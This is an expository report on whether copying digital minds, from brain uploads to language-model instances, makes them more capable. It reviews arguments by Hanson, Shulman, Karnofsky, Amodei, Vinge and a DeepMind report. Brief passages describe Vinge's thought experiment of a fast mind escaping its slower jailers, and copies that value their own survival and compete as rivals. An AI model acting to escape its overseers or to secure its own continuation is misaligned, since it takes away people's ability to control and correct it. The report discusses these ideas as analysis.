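# Copying digital minds and whether it makes them more capable

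## What it means to copy a mind, and what counts as a gain in capability

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. One kind, an upload or brain emulation, would start from a person. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Uploads of people remain hypothetical. The other kind is an AI that engineers build from scratch, on principles of computer science. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that such a mind may have little or no resemblance to the human psyche. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are of this second kind.

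*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defines digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. A broader definition, which includes any system that does the work of a mind, suits a discussion of capability better because a program can prove theorems or write software whether or not it has experiences.

Anyone who has the file of a digital mind and a computer to run it on can start another copy. No one can do this with a brain. Writers on AI disagree about whether a thousand copies of a digital mind would be far more powerful than a person or would only do a thousand times as much work.

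### What gets copied

A running program has two parts, the program itself and its memory state, which is everything it has stored since it started. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares the program to DNA and the memory state to the experiences of a lifetime. A digital computer can reproduce both without error. Copying only the program produces a mind with the original's skills but none of its recent memories, while copying the memory state as well preserves everything the original remembered up to that moment. The program and memory state saved together are a snapshot, from which the mind can be restarted any number of times. In what follows, a copy is one running instance, with or without inherited memories.

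Even a copy without memories starts with everything the original neural network learned in training. That learning is stored in the weights, the numbers that training sets and that make up most of the program. Sotala contrasts this with a human child, who takes nine months to gestate and close to two or three decades to become productive, and who costs American parents between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years (in 2010 figures). A further copy of a digital mind costs only the use of the hardware that runs it.

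Language models already work this way. A company trains a model once, stores the weights, and runs them in many users' conversations at the same time. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of this arrangement, if any, one should identify as a mind. They distinguish the model, which is the mathematical function defined by the architecture and weights, from its physical and virtual instances. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model, and a virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation. The two do not match one to one, since one processor can handle several conversations in parallel, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California. The virtual instance is therefore the nearest thing to a "copy" as this report uses the word. The weights stay the same throughout, and nothing a user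 types into one conversation reaches another unless the company adds a separate system for passing notes between them.

A conversation also has a memory state that is richer than the visible transcript. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes sets of numbers and stores them in the KV cache, which it uses to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that is much smaller than the leading systems, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin use this to argue that a conversation has more inner continuity than critics think. An engineer who saves the transcript and the cache has a snapshot of the conversation, and can start two hundred copies from it that share a past and then diverge.

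An upload's skills presumably could not be separated so neatly from its memories, since a scan that captures a brain's structure captures both. Every copy would start from the same point in the same person's life. Sotala cites an example from the researcher Carl Shulman in which an upload is copied while it is rested and motivated, works until it tires, and is then deleted and replaced from the rested snapshot. The replacement remembers nothing of its predecessor's shift, so whatever the deleted copy learned is lost unless it left a record. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or a further instance of the old one, a question that matters a good deal for ethics but has hardly any bearing on what the copies can do.

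### The claimed advantages of software over brains

This literature usually discusses copying alongside other advantages of digital minds. Sotala sorts the possible advantages into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of human thinking. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers improve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces his list. The lists overlap heavily. The table below merges them and shows how each item relates to copying.

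| Claimed advantage | What it consists of | Relation to copying |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Microprocessors switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire; more hardware can also speed up thinking and the intake of information | Accompanies it |
| Memory | People hold four or five items in working memory; a computer's memory can grow with the hardware | Accompanies it |
| Moving between machines | The same program runs on any sufficiently powerful computer | Close to copying, though only one mind remains after the move |
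| Lossless copying | Exact duplicates of program and memory state; backing up, halting and restoring | Copying proper |
| Sharing of experience | One instance passes on records, memories or skills to others | Builds on copying, since near-identical minds can share most easily |
| Editing | Engineers, or the mind itself, change the program and try out variants | Accompanies it, though spare copies make trials safer |
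| Freedom from food, space and rest | No meals, housing, illness or ageing; no built-in need for sleep | Accompanies it |

Sorting the items this way matters because arguments about digital minds often combine several of them. A mind could be fast and have an enormous memory without being copied, and the copies of a slow mind would all be slow. Sotala calculates that even a 10% advantage in speed gives a mind more than an extra month of thinking each year. Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. If they are right, such a mind would have a huge advantage even without copies. However, they infer the speed of a whole mind from the speed of its parts, and a chip may need a great many fast steps to do what one slow neuron does.

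Copies of a mind need an added mechanism to share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that periodically synchronize their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned during the previous hour. He concedes that this requires a standard format for memories, which the earliest uploads would lack. Copies of a neural network can in principle also pool the weight changes each makes as it learns. Without some such mechanism, the copies begin to diverge as soon as they start work, because each has different experiences. Sotala and Bostrom both add that copies with identical goals could co-operate without the conflicts of interest that hamper human groups, though this depends on what goals the copied mind had and on how its copies regard one another.

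Copying is prominent partly because it requires very little understanding of the mind being copied. Sotala observes that hardware advantages depend on progress in hardware, that copyability depends on having enough hardware, and that nearly all the other advantages depend on minds being easy to modify. If intelligence turns out to be a tangle of special tricks, a mind may be slow and difficult to edit, but copying it would be no harder than copying any other file. Sandberg makes a similar point about emulation, which would copy biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

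The last row of the table also needs qualifying. A faithful upload might tire even though microprocessors do not, because it would reproduce whatever makes a brain tire. This is the reason for using a rested snapshot. An AI built from scratch might never have boredom or fatigue. Digital minds would need electricity and hardware instead of food and living space, and those also cost money.

Genewein and colleagues list some drawbacks of being digital too. Analog computation could in principle use less energy. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines with far greater bandwidth may never need such models and so may not acquire them. Training on human writing seems to supply some of the missing abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether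 it supplies enough.

### What "more capable" can mean

Sotala distinguishes intelligence from optimization power. People often treat the two as the same when they talk about capability, and an argument about copies can easily shift from one to the other. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Optimization power is an agent's general ability to achieve its goals by whatever means it has, including allies and resources. A mind that gains a thousand willing helpers has gained optimization power even if nobody involved has become more intelligent.

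Bostrom's division of superintelligence into three forms gives a finer vocabulary. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions:

- A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
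- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Copying bears most directly on the collective form. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that a collective does best on parallelizable tasks, which can be split into parts and done at the same time, and that adding members or organizing them better can improve it. The quality form concerns tasks that humans cannot in practice do at all, much as other animals cannot do many of the things humans do.

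The guide also compares greater speed with greater numbers of people, using the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. From this the guide tentatively concludes that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well. It allows a possible exception because groups often combine people with different knowledge and approaches. This exception applies less readily to exact copies, which start out with the same knowledge and habits of thought. Any variety has to come from chance, different instructions or different experiences after the copying.

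These forms overlap. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by Hutter, points out that if an agent and its surroundings speed up at the same rate, only the pace of their interaction changes. If the agent alone speeds up, it has more time to reason before each decision and usually decides better, which an observer might well call greater intelligence. Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a crowd of copies might design a better mind. That would be a real but indirect gain from copying, and it presupposes that the copies can do the design work.

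For most purposes, a simpler distinction between more output and new ability is enough. The reading-group guide gives the example of a baker, who can get better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Suppose a bakery could copy its baker nine times. With enough ovens, the ten bakers would make ten times as many cakes, or the usual number in a fraction of the time. This is more output, because they are doing more of what the original baker could already do, or doing it sooner. Now suppose the original baker could never have worked out how to make croissants, even over a whole career. If the ten together manage it, they have a new ability, meaning they can solve a problem that the single mind could not solve in any practical amount of time.

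Because the definition includes the phrase "practical amount of time", adding copies can count as a gain in capability. One mind can't practically solve a problem that would take it ten thousand years, but ten thousand copies can finish it in a year if it splits cleanly into parts. The group then has a new ability, although no single copy has improved. If each step depends on the result of the one before, extra copies don't help. Whether copying adds capability therefore depends largely on which problems can be split, and on whether the copies can recognize a right answer when one of them finds it.

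Genewein and colleagues use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of these tasks, as current models already are. They use ASI, artificial superintelligence, for a system that in virtually all domains would reliably outperform well-coordinated groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

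They chose a group as the yardstick partly to avoid defining where an individual ends and a collective begins, and they allow that one ASI might consist of millions of instances. By this definition, a large enough organization of AGI copies could count as an ASI even if each copy stayed at human level. But the copies would have to make up for a difference in skill with numbers, since they would start at the level of the median person and the groups they have to beat consist of experts.

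### Three views of copying

Views on what copying adds fall roughly into three groups. Some writers regard copying as a great gain in itself. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argues that uploads might bring about a sharp transition to a world they dominate, because they could replicate quickly and cheaply. Others hold that more copies do not make a more capable mind, since each instance remains exactly as intelligent as before. Genewein and colleagues grant this but argue that large organizations of such instances could be far more capable. A third group holds that the gain depends on how the copies are joined. If they can share what they learn, divide the work and check the results, a thousand copies might work something like a research institute instead of repeating one another's mistakes.

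## The view that copying is itself a great gain

The economist Robin Hanson made the oldest detailed case for copying in 1994. His argument is economic and does not depend on the copies being cleverer than people or working together. Hanson supposes that uploading becomes possible before anyone can design an intelligent program. The first uploads would then be ordinary skilled people in an economy that still depends on human skill for much of what it produces. Copies start out fully trained, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware and investors could pay for it.

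### The copied worker

Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start without them. She might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could start with no money by borrowing the price of its hardware and repaying the loan from its wages.

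Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 human lawyers each earn $200,000 a year, and that Ana, one of the best of them, becomes an upload. Running one copy costs $20,000 a year, including loan repayments. Ana is happy for a copy to exist if it has another $10,000 a year to spend, so each copy needs an income of $30,000 a year.

The first copy earns $170,000 more than it needs. A lender can take a large share of that and still leave the copy glad to exist. The same is true of the second copy and the thousandth. As copies enter the trade, they push fees down, which attracts clients who could not afford a lawyer before.

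| Stage | Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | What one more copy of Ana would earn beyond the $30,000 it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 100,000 people | $200,000 | $170,000 |
| Copying under way | 100,000 people and 70,000 copies of Ana | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| Ana stops copying | 800,000 copies of Ana | $30,000 | Nothing |
| A cheaper rival arrives | 1,000,000 copies of Ben | $25,000 | A loss of $5,000 |

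At a wage of $120,000, another copy is still well worth making, so copying continues until the wage falls to $30,000. Human lawyers, who have to pay for food and housing, leave the trade before then. Ben, an equally good upload, would accept life as a copy on $5,000 a year beyond the cost of the hardware, so his copies work for $25,000, undercutting Ana's. An upload willing to live on even less would bring the wage closer to the $20,000 cost of the hardware, and if hardware became cheaper, the wage would fall too.

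Each lawyer now earns an eighth of the old wage, but lawyers as a group do ten times the work and earn $25 billion instead of $20 billion. The larger total depends on an assumption about how much more legal work clients buy when fees fall. Hanson expects the same pattern across the economy, with wages per head falling and total wealth rising. People who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads could grow richer even as their own skills lose value.

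Training costs explain much of the advantage. If it cost $300,000 to train Ana, a human profession would have to spend that sum again on every new lawyer, while a million copies of Ana would bring the cost down to 30 cents each. Someone must still pay to train the first upload in each trade, and Hanson expects copies to be priced like software, with the seller charging more than the cost of making another copy until the training has been paid for. Some families of copies might decide centrally how many of themselves to make, to keep the price up.

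Copying also changes who does the work. The best human lawyer can take only so many clients, and everyone else has to hire somebody worse. Once copies of the best lawyer are available at the going rate, clients have little reason to hire anyone else. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all kinds of job. This would be a large gain in output and in the average quality of work, though the copies' contracts would be no better than the original lawyer could have written.

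Hanson acknowledges limits to the argument. A large family of copies would think less diversely, which could be a handicap in creative trades, although a standardized worker with a known reputation might have an edge in contract law. Labor markets take time to absorb newcomers because people learn most of a job from their co-workers. An upload might also go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience.

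Hanson later expanded this idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a whole society of uploads, or "ems", including details such as its plumbing. The interviewer in Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. A critic at Econlib (2016) granted the premise of brain emulation but found that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". The wage argument depends on far fewer assumptions than the book does. It requires cheap copies, competent workers, open competition and a few uploads willing to copy themselves for low pay.

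### Groups of copies with one goal

In Hanson's market every copy acts in its own interest, which can leave the whole family worse off. At the second stage in the table, Ana's 70,000 copies together earn $6.3 billion a year more than they need. Any one of them could profit by lending money to fund another copy, but if they all do so the surplus disappears. This is a version of the free-rider problem, in which each member of a group does best by leaving restraint or effort to the others. Human groups deal with it through contracts, laws and supervision, which all take resources and often fail.

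Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies could avoid much of this problem. Every copy started from a saved mind initially has the same loyalties. An organization could test some copies exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting their software, and then staff itself with other copies of the same saved mind. Experience might change a copy's values, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could refrain from excess copying without help from the courts.

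A superorganism whose members accept deletion would also be more productive. It could use the rested snapshots described earlier to assign every short task to a copy at its peak. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer work, a mind could first study the material and then save a new snapshot. Two hundred copies of that snapshot could each do one part of the job without repeating the study.

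He expects more from experiments on the copies. A superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs or surgery. Most such changes would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might improve it, and the improvements would accumulate. Later generations might then do things the original could not, so copying could lead to new abilities as well as more output. If the copies have experiences, such research would be ethically appalling.

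Shulman gives several reasons why a mind might accept deletion. People who believe psychological continuity is what matters in survival might regard replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion as some soldiers accept dying for their country. Not everyone needs to think this way, because competition would favor those who do. Where wages barely cover hardware, even a modestly more productive lineage can outbid the others for computers. In the abstract of a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extends the argument from uploads to intelligent programs in general.

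### Whether shared goals produce cooperation

Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He writes that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. Two copies of Ana who both want a contract finished can still both draft the first clause, or each assume the other has checked the last one, because they can share a goal without knowing who is doing what.

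Hanson also doubts that shared values would be easy to maintain. Shulman seems to treat values as a small file that every copy can carry unchanged. In a real mind they may be mixed up with everything else, so that copies which adapt to different jobs also come to want different things. Deleting copies often prevents this drift but throws away their adaptations. There may be no easy way to merge a thousand specialists back into one template, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist for it. Hanson observes that species and human organizations achieve strong loyalty on a small scale and much less on a large one. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would supply most of the gains Shulman describes, especially since an upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy.

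Copies with "the same goal" can also conflict. If Ana wants above all to go on living, each copy of her wants its own survival, so two copies with only one computer to run on are rivals. Shulman's superorganisms need members who care about a common outcome. He suggests that a selfish upload might come to have such descendants, because if she cares equally about two future copies, she has reason to make them care about each other.

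Karnofsky addresses the question on a smaller scale in a footnote to *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, where he considers why a copy would go along with its original's experiment. The copy might believe in the project, expect a pleasant retirement in return, or regard the original as itself. The original can estimate beforehand how likely the copy is to cooperate by asking itself whether it would be willing to do the task, because the copy will begin in the same state of mind. This works well for a short errand but less well for a career, because the two have time to diverge.

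Hanson's objection is a good reason not to infer smooth teamwork from identical goals. Shared goals can reduce free-riding, but copies would still have to divide work and exchange information. The objection barely weakens the wage argument, though, because that argument does not depend on cooperation. Hanson allowed in 1994 that some families of copies "might fight constantly", but quarrelsome copies of Ana would lower legal fees just as much. Sotala adds that uploads may cooperate no better than people do, in which case their large combined wealth might not give them much power as a group.

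### Digital people and a country of geniuses

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argues that copying workers could speed up economic growth. He had earlier imagined a Duplicator, a machine that copies people, and argued that with it the economy could double every year or even every month, rather than every few decades as it has recently. He argues that digital people would have a larger effect because they could also run faster. Their growth would be self-reinforcing, since digital people can do the work needed to produce more computers, which can then run more digital people. Karnofsky considers their lack of human bodies a minor obstacle because they would not have to do every job for this cycle to continue.

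Copying also allows trial and error that is impossible in a single life. A digital person could split into hundreds of copies, each trying a different approach to a problem or a skill, and then make many copies of the most successful one. Shulman's scheme would delete the others, but they could instead retire to a pleasant virtual life, run at a slower and less expensive speed. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy practice it for several years and then compare themselves with the copy, which would show the effects far more clearly than comparing two strangers. Both examples offer more than extra output, provided that somebody can tell which copy did best.

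Karnofsky draws much of this from *The Age of Em*, but he finds the book too specific in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applies a similar idea to language models. The "powerful AI" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could then run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This makes Hanson's point about training stronger, because the owner pays for the training once and is left with the hardware to run a huge workforce. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, and some groups might get extra training for particular work. Amodei calls the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"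 and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, who take ten mental steps for every one of ours.

This picture combines high ability, great speed and many copies, so it cannot show how much the copies contribute. One such model would already be extraordinary. Copying would let its owner put it to work on every disease and every piece of software at once, without choosing among them. Amodei also expects limits, because the model may have to wait for the physical world or for slow software. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes an earlier essay in which he compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, since hiring more pilots does not help much when there are no planes left to fly.

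### Whether numbers alone could amount to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues make a bolder claim about numbers, because they start with a copy that has only human-level ability. They consider millions or billions of AGI instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than at first, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of the step from AGI to ASI. They see the central question as whether the growth in computing can last long enough.

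Their yardstick for ASI, tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, lets us put rough numbers on the claim. Fifty thousand experts would do 500,000 years of work. A million copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100 million years of work in a single year, or 200 times as much. If contributions added up, the copies would match the experts even if each year of a copy's work achieved only 1/200 as much as a year of an expert's. That leaves a lot of room for duplicated effort and for the gap in skill between a median person and an expert.

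Copying could also enlarge a workforce quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. People need years of training for this work. An owner of AI researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Genewein and colleagues call it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make no noticeable difference to progress.

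However, the copies' contributions do not always add up. Suppose the number of possibilities in a search doubles with each item added to the problem. A million copies that divide the search can handle only about 20 more items than one copy can in the same time, because 20 doublings make about a million. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute force fails in nearly all realistic domains, including chess, and that progress has come from better ways of searching. A million copies might discover a better way, but the gain would then come from the discovery, and it is unclear whether a million median minds would make it. The argument is convincing for work that comes in many separate pieces. For a single hard problem, it gives a reason to expect substantial gains from more copies but falls well short of a proof.

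### What the case assumes

The arguments so far draw on four premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Premise | What happens if it is false | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies are cheap | Only a few copies run, and wages stay high | Prices for running language models; the supply of chips and electricity |
| Copies cooperate | They duplicate or undo one another's work | Experiments that compare copies of a model working together with copies working alone |
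| The work divides into parts | Most copies wait for the results of others | Studies of how research output changes with the number of researchers; the speed of AI teams on long tasks |
| One copy is already competent | All the copies fail at the same problem | Tests that give one model thousands of attempts; the record of large teams of agents |

The writers rely on these premises to different degrees. Hanson needs cheap copies and a competent worker, but he barely has to assume division of labor because the contracts in his example arrive one at a time. Shulman's larger gains also require cooperation. Genewein and colleagues need all four premises if many copies are to make up for lower skill on a single problem, and the hardest of these for their argument to meet is that the problem can be divided.

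The premise that the copies would be competent looks much better supported than it did when Hanson and Shulman wrote. Genewein and colleagues list among current AI's achievements a formally checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Copies are also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023. They consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve more together than its members would separately.

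### Copies as beings with moral claims

Copying could matter a great deal even if it did not make digital minds more capable. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds have moral status, meaning their interests count for their own sake, copying multiplies the number of beings with that status. Population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. Digital minds might soon far outnumber people, and their combined claims on resources would grow with their numbers.

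Hanson's falling wages make those claims more urgent. If copying continues until a mind earns only what its hardware costs, people and older digital minds may be unable to live on their earnings and need a share of the wealth to survive. Aid might help only briefly, because the population could grow until it absorbed any payment. Owners would also have a financial reason to erase outdated minds and run newer ones on the same machines. Many digital minds might therefore have a mature outlook but die very young, although they could have lived for a long time. If an early death is a serious loss, the practice of replacing minds that makes Shulman's superorganisms so productive would cause that loss on an enormous scale.

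It is less certain how the claims add up. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether running the same conscious life N times is N times as valuable as running it once, or about as valuable as one life. The question matters in practice because scanning one brain and copying the result N times would probably cost less than scanning N people. In Kent's example, the emulations are isolated from the outside world and have the same surroundings and random events, so they all have exactly the same experiences. Working copies would not stay identical, since two copies of Ana with different clients would have different experiences from the first morning. This makes it harder to count them as a single life.

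## The view that more copies do not make a more capable mind

Hanson's wage argument does not depend on copies doing anything the original lawyer could not. Skeptics about copying accept that a thousand copies would produce more output but doubt that more output ever leads to new abilities. The best-known argument for this doubt appeared a year before Hanson's article and was originally about speed rather than copying.

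### A dog's mind at high speed

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) considers whether people could safely confine a machine more intelligent than themselves. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for a year in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually escape. He calls this kind of superintelligence, a human-level mind that runs fast, "weak superhumanity".

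"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human mind. Vinge finds it hard to say exactly what it would be, so he imagines speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce a human insight. The dog might learn a great deal about its surroundings, but presumably it would never arrive at the idea of a prime number. If some possible minds are as far above people as people are above dogs, speeding up a person would not produce one of those minds either.

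Speed helps Vinge's prisoner escape, but he thinks extra time is worth less to a mind that cannot grow. After a few thousand years, he writes, such a mind would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person".

### From speed to numbers

Vinge does not apply the dog example to copies, and extending it to them requires a further inference. He even suggests treating a well-connected human team as a "combination organism", and he thinks a large computer network and its users might together become superhumanly intelligent.

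A thousand dogs thinking for a year do about as much thinking as one dog whose mind runs a thousand times as fast. The fast dog could do each of the other dogs' thinking in turn, finishing a year's worth in under nine hours. If it had no human insight by the end, the pack would have had none either. The same substitution seems to work for people, and it fits the reading-group guide's tentative conclusion that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can.

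The substitution assumes, however, that the single fast mind has a very large memory or very good notes, since it has to match a thousand minds that each have their own memory. It also assumes that the members of the group start out alike. A geologist running at double speed could not replace a geologist and an engineer without first learning engineering. Exact copies are more alike than the members of any human team, at least when first made, so the argument applies more strongly to them.

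The largest assumption behind this view is that a mind is limited by the kind of thinking it can do, so that no amount of further thinking will overcome the limit. This is plausible for dogs, but the dispute is over whether it is also true of human-level minds, and the comparison with dogs cannot settle that.

Genewein and colleagues, who make one of the boldest claims for the benefits of having many copies, agree with skeptics that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent. Every copy has the same weights, so if the original fails at a problem because it lacks a necessary concept, the other copies also start without that concept.

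### What copies add to a search

Many hard problems require a long sequence of choices. A chess player has about 30 possible moves in a typical position, so looking one step ahead means considering 30 positions, two steps means 900, and *d* steps means 30 to the power *d*. If *N* copies divide this work perfectly, they can look log *N* / log 30 steps further than one copy in the same time.

| Number of copies | Extra steps they can look ahead | Why |
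|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 options at each step |
| 1,000 | About 2 | 30² = 900 |
| 1,000,000 | About 4 | 30⁴ = 810,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | About 6 | 30⁶ = 729,000,000 |

A thousand copies therefore gain about two steps, which in chess is one more move by each side. Better judgment can add far more steps. A copy with time to consider 729 million positions can look six steps ahead. If it learns to tell at a glance which five of the 30 moves in each position deserve attention, it can look twelve steps ahead by considering only 244 million. Without that judgment, looking twelve steps ahead would take 729 million copies.

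The history of computer chess broadly supports this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that exponentially more computing power only linearly increases how many moves ahead a fixed chess program can search. Its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, also seems to rise linearly. Improving the program has helped more than adding computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. The two ratings come from different sets of opponents, so the gap is approximate.

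A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, reports that chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. The post treats this as a modest return, but that depends on the scale, because when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time, or odds of about 16 to 9. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Two extra steps of depth could therefore matter a great deal between near equals.

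Chess may also be a poor guide to other work. Yudkowsky lists it alongside cases with much better returns, such as the world economy, which has grown faster than its population. He concludes that no single law relates how much thinking people do to the results they get.

Genewein and colleagues discuss the argument that more computing power means more intelligence because it allows more search. On this view, learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. They connect this argument with the "bitter lesson" of the AI researcher Richard Sutton, but they think progress has come mostly from better ways of searching.

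One of the AI achievements they list shows how much a better method can help. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short logical conditions. The hypothesis was that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Copies that try every combination face the doubling described earlier, so a billion of them can handle only about 30 more variables than one. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have since produced refutations of the hypothesis, with methods whose running time grows more slowly. The search argument does not rule out that copies could find such methods.

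### Ideas that have to meet in one mind

Other problems offer no obvious way to divide the work. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone at once because the job breaks into pieces small enough for one person. The essay contrasts this with inventing general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Ten thousand average physicists could work on it together, but nobody knows how to divide the necessary insight among them.

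The reason may be that an insight requires someone to have several ideas in mind at once and notice that they fit together. If one physicist understands gravity and another understands curved geometry, neither can see that curved geometry explains gravity. They can teach each other, but one of them must still be able to hold both ideas in mind together. A thousand copies of a mind that can combine only five ideas would each have that same limit.

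A comparison with chimpanzees makes this view more plausible. Yudkowsky notes that people have roughly four times as much cortex, the brain's outer layer, as chimpanzees do, and in many important respects get more than four times as much from their intelligence. Four chimpanzees together have about as much cortex as one person, but they cannot do a person's work. Yudkowsky warns against drawing a simple lesson about hardware from this, since human and chimpanzee brains differ in more than size.

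People can partly overcome a limited working memory by writing things down and by compressing what they know. A student who has mastered the derivative can treat it as one idea, though it once took a page to explain. One copy could compress ideas this way for the rest. This helps only if someone can find a good compression, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

Even when a group cannot divide a task, each member can suggest an idea and the group can choose the best. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulates this in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*. The quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Miles reports that the best idea averages about 125 in a group of a hundred and about 135 in a group of a thousand. These figures are too low for the spread he gives, which should produce about 150 and 165. Either way, going from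 one person to a hundred improves the best idea much more than going from a hundred to a thousand.

Miles accepts that the group of a thousand is superhuman in one sense, since even its worst choices are better than almost anything an individual suggests. But it will never choose an idea that no human could have had. The model's assumption that everyone's ideas are independent also favors the group, since copies may share the same blind spots.

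It also assumes that the group can recognize the best idea. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator thought was a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win. Miles thinks a company of human Go players would have rejected the move if anyone had proposed it. Copies have a similar problem, because the copy that judges an idea has the same judgment as the copy that proposed it. The problem is smaller in fields with an independent test of ideas, such as a proof checker or the result of a game.

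Genewein and colleagues discuss a related limit, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn concepts such as force and causality from human writing, and they may be unable to form new concepts of that depth. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, and any copies of it would lack calculus too.

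Humans also once lacked calculus, however, and eventually invented it. They had generations to do so, and they could watch the planets and drop weights. If the barrier exists, it may depend more on contact with the physical world than on the number of minds. Recent AI proofs do not settle the question, because they solve problems that mathematicians had already stated in human concepts. Genewein and colleagues add that a large group of models might go well beyond human level even if the barrier kept each individual model from doing so.

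### Organizations as superhuman agents

Sotala reports Bach's (2010) argument that the world already contains agents more powerful than individual people, such as corporations, governments, churches and universities. On this view, AGI would make these organizations more powerful, but that would not be a change in kind.

Even on this view, copying could increase capability. If a company is a more capable agent than any of its employees, then enough minds, suitably organized, form a more capable agent. Miles gives the example of SpaceX, which can design a better rocket than any one engineer could. A company of copies might do many things that no single copy could, even if it isn't a new kind of agent.

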